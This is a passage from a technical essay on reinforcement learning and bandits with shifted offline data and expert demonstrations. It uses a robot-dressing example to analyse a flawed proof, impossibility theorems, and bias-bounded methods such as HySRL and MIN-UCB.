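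This suggests letting $\lambda$ shrink to zero during training as a safeguard. With total variation, the costs $g$ lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, so they can change the comparison between two policies by at most $\lambda$. If $\lambda_k=1/\sqrt{k}$ and the subroutine solves round $k$ to accuracy $1/\sqrt{k}$, the policy from that round is within $2/\sqrt{k}$ of optimal, or within 0.1 in round 400.

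The proof needs neither convexity nor averaging over policies, and it holds even if the recordings are random noise. Convergence to an optimal policy is therefore very weak evidence that the recordings were useful. The bound also guarantees nothing early on. In round 1 it allows a loss of 2, although the largest possible loss is 1.

The adaptive weight in the experiments of Tennenholtz and colleagues does not shrink in this way. Relative to the weight on the reward, it equals the average reward divided by the average $g$, so it can rise as the robot's average reward increases. The safeguard therefore doesn't apply to their results.

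### The wrong gradient

The printed proof has two problems, and the first is the gradient that the cost player uses. Let $p$ be the learner's visitation distribution and $q$ the best-fitting expert mix. The derivative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum p\log(p/q)$ with respect to one entry of $p$ is

$$\log\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)}+1.$$

In the proof, the divergence is instead $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log(p/q)]$, which swaps the roles of learner and expert. The derivative is then given as $q/p$, but it should be $-q/p$. The pseudocode has a third version, which amounts to $p/q$ when read entry by entry.

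Suppose the expert mix has 40% of one action and 60% of another, but the learner chooses them 10% and 90% of the time. The cost should be higher for the second action, which the learner overuses.

| Formula for the cost | Underused action | Overused action |
|---|---|---|
| $\log(p/q)+1$, the correct derivative | −0.39 | 1.41 |
| $q/p$, in the proof | 4 | 0.67 |
| $p/q$, in the pseudocode | 0.25 | 1.5 |

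The pseudocode's version is half the derivative of the $\chi^2$ divergence and correctly pushes the learner toward the expert, whereas the proof's version would push it away.

The pseudocode also updates the cost incorrectly. It adds the new gradient to the old cost and divides the sum by $k$, which does not give a running average. If the gradients stay about the same size, the cost in round 100 is about 1% of a gradient's size. The penalty would shrink toward zero, and the algorithm would converge because the demonstrations no longer affect it.

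Fixing this is straightforward. The cost player should compute the correct derivative at the average of the earlier visitation distributions, as follow-the-leader requires.

### Why follow-the-leader can fail

The second, more serious problem is that Tennenholtz and colleagues complete their proof by citing a lemma from Zahavy and colleagues that assumes a cost player with low regret. The lemma doesn't prove that follow-the-leader has low regret for every convex penalty.

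Zahavy and colleagues assume that all costs are bounded. They also point out that follow-the-leader against a best response is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method, and their pseudocode for it requires a "convex and smooth function". Smooth means that the gradient changes at most in proportion to the change in the visitation distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one of their example objectives, but it violates both the boundedness and smoothness assumptions because $\log(p/q)$ goes to minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero.

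The condition matters because follow-the-leader does poorly against arbitrary losses but has low regret when the losses are strongly convex (*Acceleration through Optimistic No-Regret Dynamics*, 2018). Strongly convex losses curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and the cost player's losses have this property when the penalty is smooth.

Zhao and Gordon (2017), in *Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Symmetric-NMF under Simplicial Constraint*, construct a convex, piecewise linear function on which Frank–Wolfe fails to reach the minimum from almost every starting point. They also give a similar function on which it succeeds, so smoothness is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. Total variation is also piecewise linear, and the same failure can occur in the dressing task.

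Suppose all patients are alike and there is no shift. The caregiver's gentle pull leaves the patient's arm bent half the time and straight the other half. The robot could also use a rough pull that always leaves the arm bent, or another that always leaves it straight. After any pull, the arm stays as it is, no further choices are possible, and both positions earn 1 per step. On the first step, only the gentle pull earns 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the gentle pull is worth 1 and each rough pull is worth 0.9.

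Let $\lambda=1$, and suppose the robot's initial policy uses the bending pull 60% of the time and the straightening pull 40%. Bent arms are then more common than in the recordings, so they get a cost of $\tfrac12$ and straight arms get $-\tfrac12$. The first-step costs are $\tfrac12$ for the rough pulls and $-\tfrac12$ for the gentle one. Under the augmented reward, the straightening pull is worth 1.3, the gentle pull 1.05 and the bending pull 0.4.

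The robot therefore switches to the straightening pull for every patient. Straight arms are then too common in the new average, so the robot switches to the bending pull. It keeps alternating between the two and never tries the gentle pull, even though that pull has the highest reward and no penalty. The average policy earns 0.9 no matter how many rounds the algorithm runs. Every assumption from the previous examples holds here, so convexity alone is not enough for the proof.

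The Kullback–Leibler divergence would avoid this particular trap by giving the untried gentle pull an infinite bonus, but the subroutine's sample bound doesn't apply to infinite rewards.

There are at least two ways to repair the theorem. With total variation, the cost player can use online mirror descent, which adjusts the costs gradually instead of recomputing them from scratch. Its average regret falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$ when costs are bounded, so the $1/\epsilon^4$ rate still holds. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) reports that replacing Frank–Wolfe with an online algorithm greatly reduced the number of samples required for an exploration objective whose gradient also becomes infinite near zero.

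The other repair is to smooth the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lin and colleagues do this by adding a small constant $\tau$ to every entry:

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(p(s,a)+\tau\big)\log\frac{p(s,a)+\tau}{q(s,a)+\tau}.$$

This penalty is still nonnegative and is zero when $p=q$, so a solution of the reweighted objective is optimal for the true reward. With $\tau=0.01$, no cost is larger than about 5.6. Choosing the best-fitting mix of patients keeps the penalty smooth, so follow-the-leader has low regret again. The total number of samples then grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^3$, although a smaller $\tau$ makes the constant larger.

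Both repairs apply to problems with finitely many states and actions. They don't cover the version Tennenholtz and colleagues tested, in which neural networks represent the costs and the policy, and PPO improves the policy a little in each round instead of solving that round's problem.

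## Why data with an unknown shift need not speed up learning

Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that recordings can't do lasting harm, but not that using them reduces the number of interactions with patients needed for learning. Later work shows why proving such a reduction requires further assumptions. Without some limit on the shift, no method can both learn faster than the reward-only baseline when the old data are accurate and learn at least as fast as it when they are misleading. These theorems cover old data of any kind, including records of rewards, so applying them to expert demonstrations takes some extra reasoning.

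### Two holds and two possible worlds

The simplest case is a bandit, a task with a single state in which each action gives a random reward. Suppose the robot has 10,000 patients, all alike. For each, it chooses hold $b$ or hold $c$ and receives a comfort score, which varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Its regret is the total score it loses compared with always using the better hold. The robot also has unlimited scores from an older clinic, where $b$ averaged 0 and $c$ averaged −0.5.

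*Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) compares two worlds with identical old data. In world 1, the new clinic matches the old one. In world 2, $b$ still averages 0 but $c$ averages 0.5, so the old data favour the wrong hold. The scores for $b$ are the same in both worlds, so the robot has to try $c$ to find out which world it is in.

A robot that ignored the old data could try each hold on 100 patients and then keep the one with the higher average. Its expected regret would be about 51 in either world, with 50 from the trials and 1 from the small chance of keeping the wrong hold. Suppose another robot relies on the old data and, in world 1, tries $c$ on only two patients on average. Its regret is 1 in world 1 but must be much higher in world 2.

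The proof measures how well the robot can tell the worlds apart, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One try of $c$ contributes $(0.5-(-0.5))^2/2=0.5$, so two tries contribute 1. The old data contribute nothing, however many there are, because they have the same distribution in both worlds. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then gives, for any event $E$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_1(E)+\Pr\nolimits_2(\text{not }E)\;\ge\;\tfrac12 e^{-1}\approx 0.184.$$

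In world 1, the robot tries $c$ twice on average, so the probability that it uses $c$ for more than 5,000 of its 10,000 patients is at most 2/5,000. In world 2, it must therefore use $b$ for at least half of its patients with a probability of at least 0.183. Each of those patients adds 0.5 to the regret, so the expected regret is at least 459.

The same calculation for more cautious robots gives the following limits.

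| Average tries of $c$ in world 1 | Regret in world 1 | Regret in world 2 is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 459 |
| 4 | 2 | 167 |
| 6 | 3 | 59 |
| 8 | 4 | 19 |

The old data don't give the robot any better options than these. The data look the same in both worlds, so a robot that knew the two possibilities could have generated the data itself. The robot can use the data to decide how much risk to take, but they don't reduce the risk.

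The robot needs only a few extra tries for protection here because the two holds differ so much. If $c$ averaged −0.05 or 0.05 instead, each try would contribute a hundredth as much to the divergence, and the robot would need a hundred times as many tries for the same protection.

Cheung and Lyu's impossibility theorem uses a gap that shrinks like $T^{-\beta}$ as the number of rounds $T$ grows, for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1/2. Their reward-only baseline is UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method that picks the action whose average could plausibly be the highest. UCB's regret is at most of order $T^{\beta}\log T$. If another method improves on this by a factor of $T^{\epsilon}$ when the old data are accurate, its regret is at least of order $T^{1-\beta}$ in some case where the old data are misleading. For example, with $\beta=1/4$, a method that improves on $T^{1/4}\log T$ by this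 factor when the data are accurate has regret of at least order $T^{3/4}$ in a misleading case.

Another of their theorems rules out smaller reductions in regret in the long run, at least for normally distributed rewards. If a method's regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$, however large the shift, then as $T$ grows, each inferior action adds at least about $2\log T/\Delta$ to its regret, where $\Delta$ is the action's gap to the best one. The same minimum applies to learners without any old data.

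Cheung and Lyu point out that, by their theorem, the learner cannot beat UCB by estimating the shift as it goes and then deciding how far to trust the old data. To measure the shift for $c$, the robot has to try $c$, and the old data was meant to save those tries. It needs outside information, such as a bias bound, to beat UCB.

### Naming the best action

In some applications only the final choice matters. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025) study a learner that must name the best action with an error probability of at most $\delta$, using as few new trials as possible, in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*. They state that any method that saves trials when the old data are accurate must use more trials than a reward-only learner in some case where the old data are misleading.

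The printed proof doesn't establish this. One step requires the divergence for error rates of $\delta$ and $\delta/2$ to exceed the divergence for two error rates of $\delta$ by a factor that grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. The actual ratio is about 1.15 at $\delta=0.01$ and falls to 1.05 at $\delta=10^{-6}$.

However, a lemma from the same paper leads to a simpler and stronger conclusion. Let the old data be the same in both worlds, as in Cheung and Lyu's argument, and let $\delta=0.05$. In the first world $b$ averages 0 and $c$ averages −0.5, as in the old clinic. In the second, both average about −0.25, with $c$ very slightly ahead. The robot must answer $b$ in the first world and $c$ in the second, with at least 95% probability each time. According to the lemma, the total divergence from its new trials must then be at least

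$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 2.65.$$

Each trial of either hold contributes only $0.25^2/2\approx 0.031$, so the robot needs about 85 patients on average even if the old data are exactly right. By the same calculation, a robot with no old data also needs about 85.

If performance were measured by regret, a robot could do well in one world by accepting a large loss in the other. Here it can't, because stopping early in the first world would break its error guarantee in the second. Accurate old data don't lower this minimum as long as the guarantee has to cover every possible shift.

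### Why a tiny dynamics shift can matter

These results allow the new environment to differ from the old one by any amount. But old data often doesn't speed up learning even when the two environments are known to be very similar, as the makers of the dressing robot might know about their two clinics. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a reward of at most 1 per step. The learner has data from a source environment, and the deployment environment differs from it only in its transition probabilities. For every state and action, the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most $\alpha$.

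Their Theorem 1 applies when $\alpha$ is at least $48\epsilon/H^2$ and $\epsilon$ is at most 1/48. For any algorithm, there is then a source and a deployment environment for which the algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples from deployment to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. The best reward-only methods need about the same number, up to logarithmic factors. With $H=20$ and $\epsilon=1/48$, the theorem already applies at $\alpha=0.0025$, a quarter of a percentage point.

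We can translate the example in their proof into the dressing task. The sleeve starts in one of $S$ positions, and at each step the robot chooses one of $A$ pulls. Whichever it chooses, nothing changes 95% of the time. In the source environment, every pull slides the sleeve on 2.5% of the time and snags it 2.5% of the time. Once the sleeve is on, the robot earns a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode. After a snag, it earns nothing. The deployment environment is the same except that each position has one better pull, which slides the sleeve on 2.75% of the time and snags it 2.25% of the time.

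The small difference matters because the reward continues for the rest of the episode. A robot that always uses the better pull earns 3.94 per episode on average, compared with 3.58 for one that never does. This gap of 0.36 is about 17 times the permitted error of 1/48.

Even with unlimited source data, the robot learns only that all pulls are equally good in the source environment, which doesn't help it tell which is better in deployment. It has to learn that separately for each position. When the sleeve moves at all, the better pull slides it on 55% of the time instead of 50%. For this difference to reach two standard errors, the robot needs to see the sleeve move about 400 times, which takes about 8,000 tries of that one pull.

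The theorem's constants are more conservative. At $H=20$ and $\epsilon=1/48$, the proof gives a minimum of 250 samples per pair of position and pull. With ten positions and four pulls, that is 10,000 steps, or 500 episodes. Ten times the accuracy raises the minimum a hundredfold, and a shift of 0.00025 is then enough for the theorem to apply.

Similar dynamics give the robot a good start. A shift of $\alpha$ changes the total reward of any policy by at most $\alpha H(H-1)/2$, which is 0.475 here. Someone who knows the source environment perfectly can therefore compute a policy within 0.95 of the deployment optimum before the first patient arrives. But the remaining improvement can still take as many samples as learning from scratch. We could be sure that the source's best policy is within 1/48 of the deployment optimum only if $\alpha$ were below about 0.000055.

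"Worst case" means we fix the algorithm first and then look for a pair of environments on which it does badly. In the proof, Qu and colleagues average over every way of assigning one better pull to each position, so a typical member of this family is hard. But the family is unusual, because all the pulls are equally good in the source. If one pull slid the sleeve on with probability 0.04 and the others with probability 0.01, a shift of 0.0025 couldn't change which pull was best.

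The size of the shift in the example also depends on the target accuracy $\epsilon$. Qu and colleagues argue that in practice the difference between two environments usually has nothing to do with $\epsilon$. They avoid the hard cases by assuming a separable shift, which rules out nonzero differences too small to detect with few samples.

### Do the limits apply to expert demonstrations?

The old data in these theorems can come from any policy. An expert's demonstrations usually lack rewards, but the learner knows that the expert's actions were optimal in the environment where the expert worked. No published lower bound seems to address how fast a learner can improve from reward when it also has demonstrations from a shifted environment.

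The closest result is from Goel and colleagues, who prove that even in a one-step task, a learner that must choose from a given set of policies needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ demonstrations if the expert acts partly at random. For deterministic experts, their method needs about $1/\epsilon^2$. Both figures are for demonstrations from the training environment, and the learner never receives a reward, so neither figure limits how fast a learner can learn from reward.

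The two-world argument extends to experts, although neither Cheung and Lyu nor Qu and colleagues make this extension. In the bandit example, an optimal expert at the old clinic always uses $b$, whichever world the new clinic is in. The recordings are therefore the same in both worlds, so knowing that the expert was optimal doesn't help to distinguish them. A robot with unlimited scores from the old clinic could already work out that $b$ was best there. In the example from Qu and colleagues, every policy is optimal in the source environment, so the expert's choice of pull gives no information about deployment. Both limits therefore still apply if the rewards or the dynamics can change for the same kind of patient.

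Expert data can help more when the shift is only in context. Under the support condition, the expert has met every kind of patient that the robot will meet, and the best action for each kind is the same in both clinics. Suppose there are 100 holds and plentiful recordings show only five of them. If the expert was optimal for every kind of patient, each patient in deployment has an optimal hold among these five, whatever the mix of patients. The robot can discard the other 95 and run a reward-only method on these five. The worst-case regret of a good bandit method grows like $\sqrt{KT}$ with $K$ actions over $T$ rounds, so discarding the 95 holds lowers the regret bound for each kind of patient by a factor of about 4.5.

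This saving is possible under any context shift. It is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the support condition and the expert's optimality limit what kind of shift can occur, though not its size.

Under the same assumptions, the recordings can also be almost useless. Suppose there are 20 kinds of patient and two holds, $b$ and $c$, and the recordings show both holds but not the kind of patient. There are 1,048,576 ways to assign a hold to each kind. The recordings rule out only "always $b$" and "always $c$", because any other assignment could have produced the same recordings with a suitable mix of patients. The robot still has to use reward to learn the right hold for almost every kind of patient, unless the recorded states contain information about the context.

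### What is still possible

The theorems exclude a promise that covers every shift, but old data can still help on many ordinary problems. *Self-Tuning Bandits over Unknown Covariate-Shifts* (2020) analyses a bandit in which the learner sees the context, and only the mix of contexts changes, by an unknown amount. Roughly speaking, $n_P$ rounds of past experience noticeably lower the regret over $n_Q$ new rounds once

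$$n_P > n_Q^{(2+\alpha+d+\gamma)/(2+\alpha+d)}.$$

$d$ is the number of context features, $\gamma$ measures how thinly the old data cover the new contexts, and $\alpha$ is larger when near-ties between actions are rarer. With $d=2$, $\alpha=1$ and 1,000 new patients, the threshold is about 4,000 past patients if $\gamma=1$ and a million if $\gamma=5$. But unlike the dressing robot's recordings, the old data include contexts and rewards.

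In experiments without a shift, even a few demonstrations can help. In *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (2023), ten demonstrations substantially reduced a bandit learner's regret, and the reduction was larger when the expert was more competent. *Informed Posterior Sampling* (2023) tested a learner whose model of how the expert behaves was wrong. For each of five kinds of expert in each of three environments, its average regret over 20 runs was lower than a reward-only learner's. These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems, since the expert and the learner faced the same environment.

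An engineer may also accept some risk for a gain on average. In the bandit example, a robot that always uses $b$ has no regret if the old data are right and a regret of 5,000 if they are wrong. On average, it beats the reward-only robot's regret of 51 only if the old data are wrong in fewer than about one clinic in 100. The engineer would need a good reason from outside the old data to be that confident.

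ARROW-CB, a 2019 algorithm that Cheung and Lyu discuss, needs no bias bound and instead hedges between ignoring the old data and using them. It has a better guarantee than conventional methods when the learner chooses among a very large set of context-dependent policies and the shift is small. In an ordinary bandit, its regret guarantee is at best of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 585, compared with 141 for $\sqrt{KT}$, ignoring constants.

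Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, study tasks with many steps, where simply pooling old and new data can make regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Their algorithm benefits from old data when the shift is small and otherwise matches the reward-only guarantee, but it requires a bound on the bias.

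## Using shifted data when something is known about the shift

Even if nobody has measured how the new clinic differs from the old one, the makers of the dressing robot may know an upper limit on the difference, called a bias bound. For example, they might know that no pull's chance of snagging the sleeve has changed by more than 2 percentage points. The robot can then use the old data from the first patient, with an allowance for error.

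They might instead know the minimum size of any change. In a separable shift, each action in each state either works exactly as before or differs by at least a known amount. The old data may be badly wrong in places, but the robot can find those places quickly because large differences show up after a few tries. The number of tries needed to detect a difference is roughly proportional to one over its square, so a difference of 0.4 takes about 1/25,600 as many tries as the difference of 0.0025 in the earlier example of slightly better pulls.

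In tasks with many steps, the methods below use old data to estimate which states actions lead to. This data can be demonstrations without rewards if the robot knows the reward function or can learn it easily. But the recordings must contain the whole state. If the caregiver chose each pull based on an impairment that wasn't recorded, the recorded outcomes can mislead the robot.

### Searching for what has changed

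Qu and colleagues designed HySRL (hybrid separable-transfer reinforcement learning) for separable shifts. The engineer has to supply the minimum size $\beta$ of any shift, measured in total variation, and a reachability constant $\sigma$. Reachability means that for every pair of state and action, some policy gets there at some step with probability at least $\sigma$. HySRL then looks for a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in three steps:

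1. **Decide whether to use the old data.** HySRL drops them if $\sigma\beta\le\epsilon\sqrt{S/H}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ the number of steps per episode. In that case it learns from deployment alone.
2. **Find the shifted pairs.** The robot ignores reward and goes where its estimates are least certain, until it knows every pair's transition probabilities to within $\beta/4$. It marks a pair as shifted if this estimate differs from the old data by more than $\beta/2$. The old data must also be accurate to within $\beta/4$, so that an unchanged pair appears to differ by at most $\beta/2$ and a changed pair by at least $\beta/2$.
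3. **Learn mainly in the shifted region.** The robot plans with old data for the unmarked pairs and new data for the marked ones. It adds a bonus to actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Plentiful old data keep the bonuses small for unmarked pairs, so the robot mostly explores the marked ones.

Let $A$ be the number of actions and $|\mathcal B|$ the number of shifted pairs. Theorem 2 states that, with high probability, HySRL finds such a policy using a number of deployment samples of order

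$$\min\left(\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2},\;\; \frac{H^3|\mathcal B|}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^2S^2A}{(\sigma\beta)^2}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first expression is the reward-only rate. In the second, the robot pays for learning in the shifted region and for the search. The cost of the search does not depend on the accuracy $\epsilon$, so it is a fixed fee that only pays off when the engineer wants high accuracy.

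Suppose there are 16 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode. Six of the 64 pairs have shifted, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.4. Without constants and logarithms, the theorem gives these numbers of samples:

| Accuracy $\epsilon$ | Search | Learning in the shifted region | Total with old data | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.2 million | 4.8 million | 15.0 million | 51.2 million |
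| 0.5 | 10.2 million | 0.2 million | 10.4 million | 2.0 million |

At $\epsilon=0.1$, the old data save about 36 million samples. At $\epsilon=0.5$, the search alone takes five times as many samples as learning from scratch, so the robot should drop the old data. HySRL's rule is correct in both cases and switches from using the old data to dropping them at an accuracy of about 0.22.

The rule can't take the number of shifted pairs into account, because the robot doesn't know it yet. If all 64 pairs had shifted at $\epsilon=0.1$, the robot would need 61 million samples instead of 51 million. HySRL searches only when the bound for the search is below the reward-only bound, so by these formulas it never needs more than twice the reward-only number.

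### Reachability and the amount of old data

The search needs many more samples if some states are hard to reach. With $\sigma=0.1$ instead of 0.5, it would need 256 million. The robot also has to visit bad states on purpose, for instance by snagging sleeves to see what happens next. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* that this may be infeasible in large or safety-critical environments. They also doubt that real shifts are separable, because differences between two environments can be any size.

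Theorem 2 also requires a lot of old data. For every pair, the source data must contain on the order of

$$\frac{H^3}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{S}{\beta^2}$$

samples. At $\epsilon=0.1$ this is about 800,000 per pair, or 51 million in total, which is as many as the reward-only learner would collect in deployment. The old data replace new samples but don't reduce the total number needed.

Expert demonstrations rarely cover every pair. A caregiver who always makes the same choice in a given state leaves records for at most 16 of the 64 pairs. Qu and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by treating poorly recorded pairs like shifted ones. The robot then needs about 49 million samples even if all six shifted pairs are among the 48 without records, and the saving falls from 36 million to under 3 million. If the makers have data from several clinics, the robot has to relearn only the pairs that differ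 from all of them.

### HySRL in a small grid world

Qu and colleagues tested HySRL on a 4-by-4 grid, with 20 steps per episode. A move succeeded 95% of the time and otherwise went in a wrong direction. The deployment environment had three additional traps, squares that the agent could not leave. The old data came from 100,000 episodes without these traps. Averaged over five runs, HySRL learned the optimal policy after about 1 million deployment steps, while BPI-UCBVI, a strong reward-only method, converged more slowly.

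The theorem predicts a much smaller advantage than the test showed. With 12 shifted pairs and the test's values of $\sigma$ and $\beta$, the formulas give 42 million samples with the old data and 51 million without. Both methods needed far fewer because the researchers multiplied the exploration bonuses by 0.002, and those in HySRL's search by one millionth. The guarantee does not apply with bonuses this small. The old data also contained only 2 million steps. Qu and colleagues consider this enough for the theorem, but the theorem requires 51 million when its constants are set to 1.

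HySRL was also tested with the wrong shift size. It assumed that any shift was at least 0.45, but the success rate of moves in deployment was between 90% and 55%, a shift of 0.05 to 0.4. HySRL's policy got only slightly worse and still beat the baseline's after 100,000 episodes.

With $\beta=0.45$, the threshold for marking a pair is 0.225, so HySRL can still detect the larger of these shifts. The smaller ones probably did little harm because they made every move less reliable by the same amount, which rarely changes the best direction. The grid-world test doesn't show that HySRL can handle small shifts that do change the best action, as in the example of the slightly better pulls.

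### MIN-UCB and the bias bound

Cheung and Lyu's MIN-UCB method avoids their own impossibility theorem by requiring a limit $V(a)$ on how far each action's average reward can have shifted. It applies to bandits, where the old data are recorded rewards.

Suppose the robot has tried an action $n$ times with average reward $\hat r$, and the old data contain $m$ rewards for it with average $\hat x$. MIN-UCB computes two optimistic estimates:

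$$U_{\text{new}}=\hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{n}},\qquad U_{\text{all}}=\frac{n\hat r+m\hat x}{n+m}+\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{n+m}}+\frac{m}{n+m}\,V.$$

The factor $\ell$ grows slowly with the number of rounds. The square-root terms allow for chance, and the last term allows for the shift. With high probability, both estimates are at least as high as the action's true average, so the smaller one is closer to it. MIN-UCB uses the smaller estimate for each action and picks the action for which it is highest.

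Suppose hold $b$ from the earlier example averages 0. After 100 patients, the robot has tried hold $c$ ten times, with an average score of −0.3. The old clinic has 1,000 scores for $c$, which average −0.5. Here $\ell$ is about 32, and the estimate for $c$ from new data alone is 1.48, high enough that the robot might well try $c$ again.

| Bias bound $V$ | Estimate from all data | Estimate MIN-UCB uses |
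|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

With $V=0.2$, the robot will almost certainly not use $c$ again in its 10,000 patients, because its estimate for $b$ stays above 0 with high probability. With $V=2$, the old scores have no effect. An engineer who knows nothing about the shift can set $V$ to infinity, which turns MIN-UCB into ordinary UCB.

### What each old record saves

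UCB's regret for an inferior action is of order $\log T/\Delta$ over $T$ rounds, where $\Delta$ is the gap between that action and the best one. Cheung and Lyu prove that MIN-UCB lowers this by a saving term,

$$m\,\Delta\,\max\Big\{1-\frac{\omega}{\Delta},\,0\Big\}^2,\qquad \omega=V+\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ are the action's true averages in the two environments. The regret bound for the action can't fall below $\Delta$, because MIN-UCB tries every action once.

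The saving is positive exactly when $\mu_{\text{old}}+V$ is below the best action's average in deployment, which means the old average and the bias bound together rule out the inferior action as the best one. Each old record then replaces $(1-\omega/\Delta)^2$ new tries.

The direction of the shift also matters. In the following cases, $c$ averages −0.5 in the new clinic, $b$ averages 0, and $V$ is 0.2.

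| Average of $c$ in the old clinic | $\omega$ | New tries replaced by 100 old scores |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0 | 100 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 36 |
| −0.3 | 0.4 | 4 |

The old scores help most when they make the inferior hold look worse than it is, because the robot then rejects it sooner. Unshifted data help less in this example, because the robot still has to allow for a shift of up to 0.2.

Cheung and Lyu also prove a nearly matching lower bound for any method that keeps its regret below a fixed power of $T$ for every shift the bias bound allows. The lower bound contains almost the same saving term, so there is little room for a better method with the same information.

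If the gaps between actions can be arbitrarily small, the bias bound has to be much tighter. Without logarithms, and with $m$ old rewards for each of $A$ actions, MIN-UCB's worst-case regret is of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{AT},\;\; T\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T/A+m}}+V\right)\right\}.$$

With two holds, 10,000 patients and 10,000 old scores per hold, the reward-only rate is 141 and the other expression is $82+10{,}000\,V$, so the old data improve the worst case only if $V$ is below about 0.006. In the worst case, the holds differ by roughly 0.01, and a bias bound of 0.2 is too loose to tell which is better, though it is tight enough for holds that differ by 0.5.

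In simulations with four actions and 100 runs per setting, MIN-UCB used the old data well when $V$ was small and performed like UCB when $V$ was large. Two other methods, one that always used the estimate from all data and one that treated the old data as unbiased, did worse when $V$ was large. More old data increased the improvement over UCB when $V=0.1$ but made little difference when $V=0.3$.

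Cheung and Lyu cite earlier work that constructed a bias bound by cross-validation. For the dressing robot, the bound could come from admissions registers. Suppose these show that the share of patients with tremor differs by at most 10 percentage points between the clinics. In the earlier example, the caregiver's first pull snagged 40 points more often on patients with tremor, so its overall snag rate would differ by at most 4 points between the clinics. This bound holds only if the caregiver used that pull on all kinds of patient alike.

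### From single choices to many steps

Wu and colleagues extend the idea to tasks with many steps with MIN-UCB-VI, where VI stands for value iteration. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the engineer supplies a limit $\nu(s,a)$ on the sum of absolute differences between the old and new transition probabilities. This sum is twice the total variation distance. The method doesn't require shifts to be separable or the robot to reach every state.

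Before each episode, MIN-UCB-VI works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it makes one optimistic estimate of the future reward from deployment data and another from all the data, and keeps the smaller. The estimate from all the data includes a bias term,

$$H\,\nu(s,a)\,\frac{m}{n+m},$$

where $m$ and $n$ count the old and new visits to that pair. The factor $H$ is there because one wrong prediction about the next state can affect the reward for the rest of the episode.

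The saving term has the same form as before, but $H\tilde\nu$ replaces $\omega$, where $\tilde\nu$ is of order $H^2\nu$ for small shifts. Old data about an action are therefore guaranteed to help only if $H^3\nu$ is below the action's gap $\Delta$. With 20 steps and a gap of 1, $\nu$ must be below 1/8,000, even with constants set to 1. In the register example, the snag rate differs by up to 4 percentage points, so $\nu$ is 0.08 and $H^3\nu$ is 640, which is larger than any possible gap because the total reward is at most 20.

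Part of this may come from the analysis, since Wu and colleagues note that a finer proof could improve the dependence on $H$. Their lower bound has $H^2\nu$ in place of $H^3\nu$. But $H^2\nu$ is still 32 in this example, so a tighter proof alone would not guarantee a saving.

### Choosing the final policy

Wu and colleagues propose MAX-LCB-VI for a robot that must eventually stop experimenting and so needs a reliable final policy more than an optimistic one. The method subtracts the allowances for chance and shift instead of adding them, which gives two pessimistic estimates for each state and action. Both are probably below the true value, so the larger one is closer to it. In each state, the final policy picks the action whose larger estimate is highest.

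This method benefits directly from good demonstrations. Let $N$ be the number of old episodes and $K$ the number of new ones. The final policy's shortfall is at most of order

$$H\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{SA}{K}},\;\; H\nu_{\max}+\sqrt{\frac{S}{N/C+K/A}}\right\}.$$

$\nu_{\max}$ is the largest value of $\nu(s,a)$. $C$ measures how well the old data cover what the robot needs to do. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs and steps, of how often the best deployment policy visits a pair to how often the old policy visited it at the same step in the old environment. $C$ is 1 if the expert was optimal and nothing has shifted, and infinite if the best policy does something the expert never did, in which case the old episodes contribute nothing to the bound.

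In the denominator, each demonstration counts as much as $A/C$ episodes of the robot's own exploration, which is four episodes when there are four actions and $C=1$. If there are 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 exploration episodes, with 16 states and 20 steps as before, then ignoring constants, the reward-only bound is 1.6 and the bound with demonstrations is $0.72+400\,\nu_{\max}$. The demonstrations improve the guarantee only if $\nu_{\max}$ is below about 0.0022.

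The bias term $H^2\nu_{\max}$ is unavoidable in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound that contains it and matches the upper bound, up to logarithms, when $C$ is at least $A$. But they prove the lower bound only for $C$ of at least 2, so it doesn't cover near-perfect demonstrations.

Pessimism may be less useful while the robot is still learning. In a related setting, Zhang and Sinclair's analysis and simulations suggest that a learner benefits more from using old data as efficiently as possible than from making cautious estimates with them.

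### Tests with a known bound

Wu and colleagues tested both methods in the same kind of grid world as Qu and colleagues. In the tests of MIN-UCB-VI, moves succeeded 95% of the time in deployment and 75%, 45% or 25% of the time in the old data, which was collected by taking random actions. MIN-UCB-VI had lower regret than the reward-only baseline throughout. A version that always used the estimate from all data did worse than the baseline when the shift was large.

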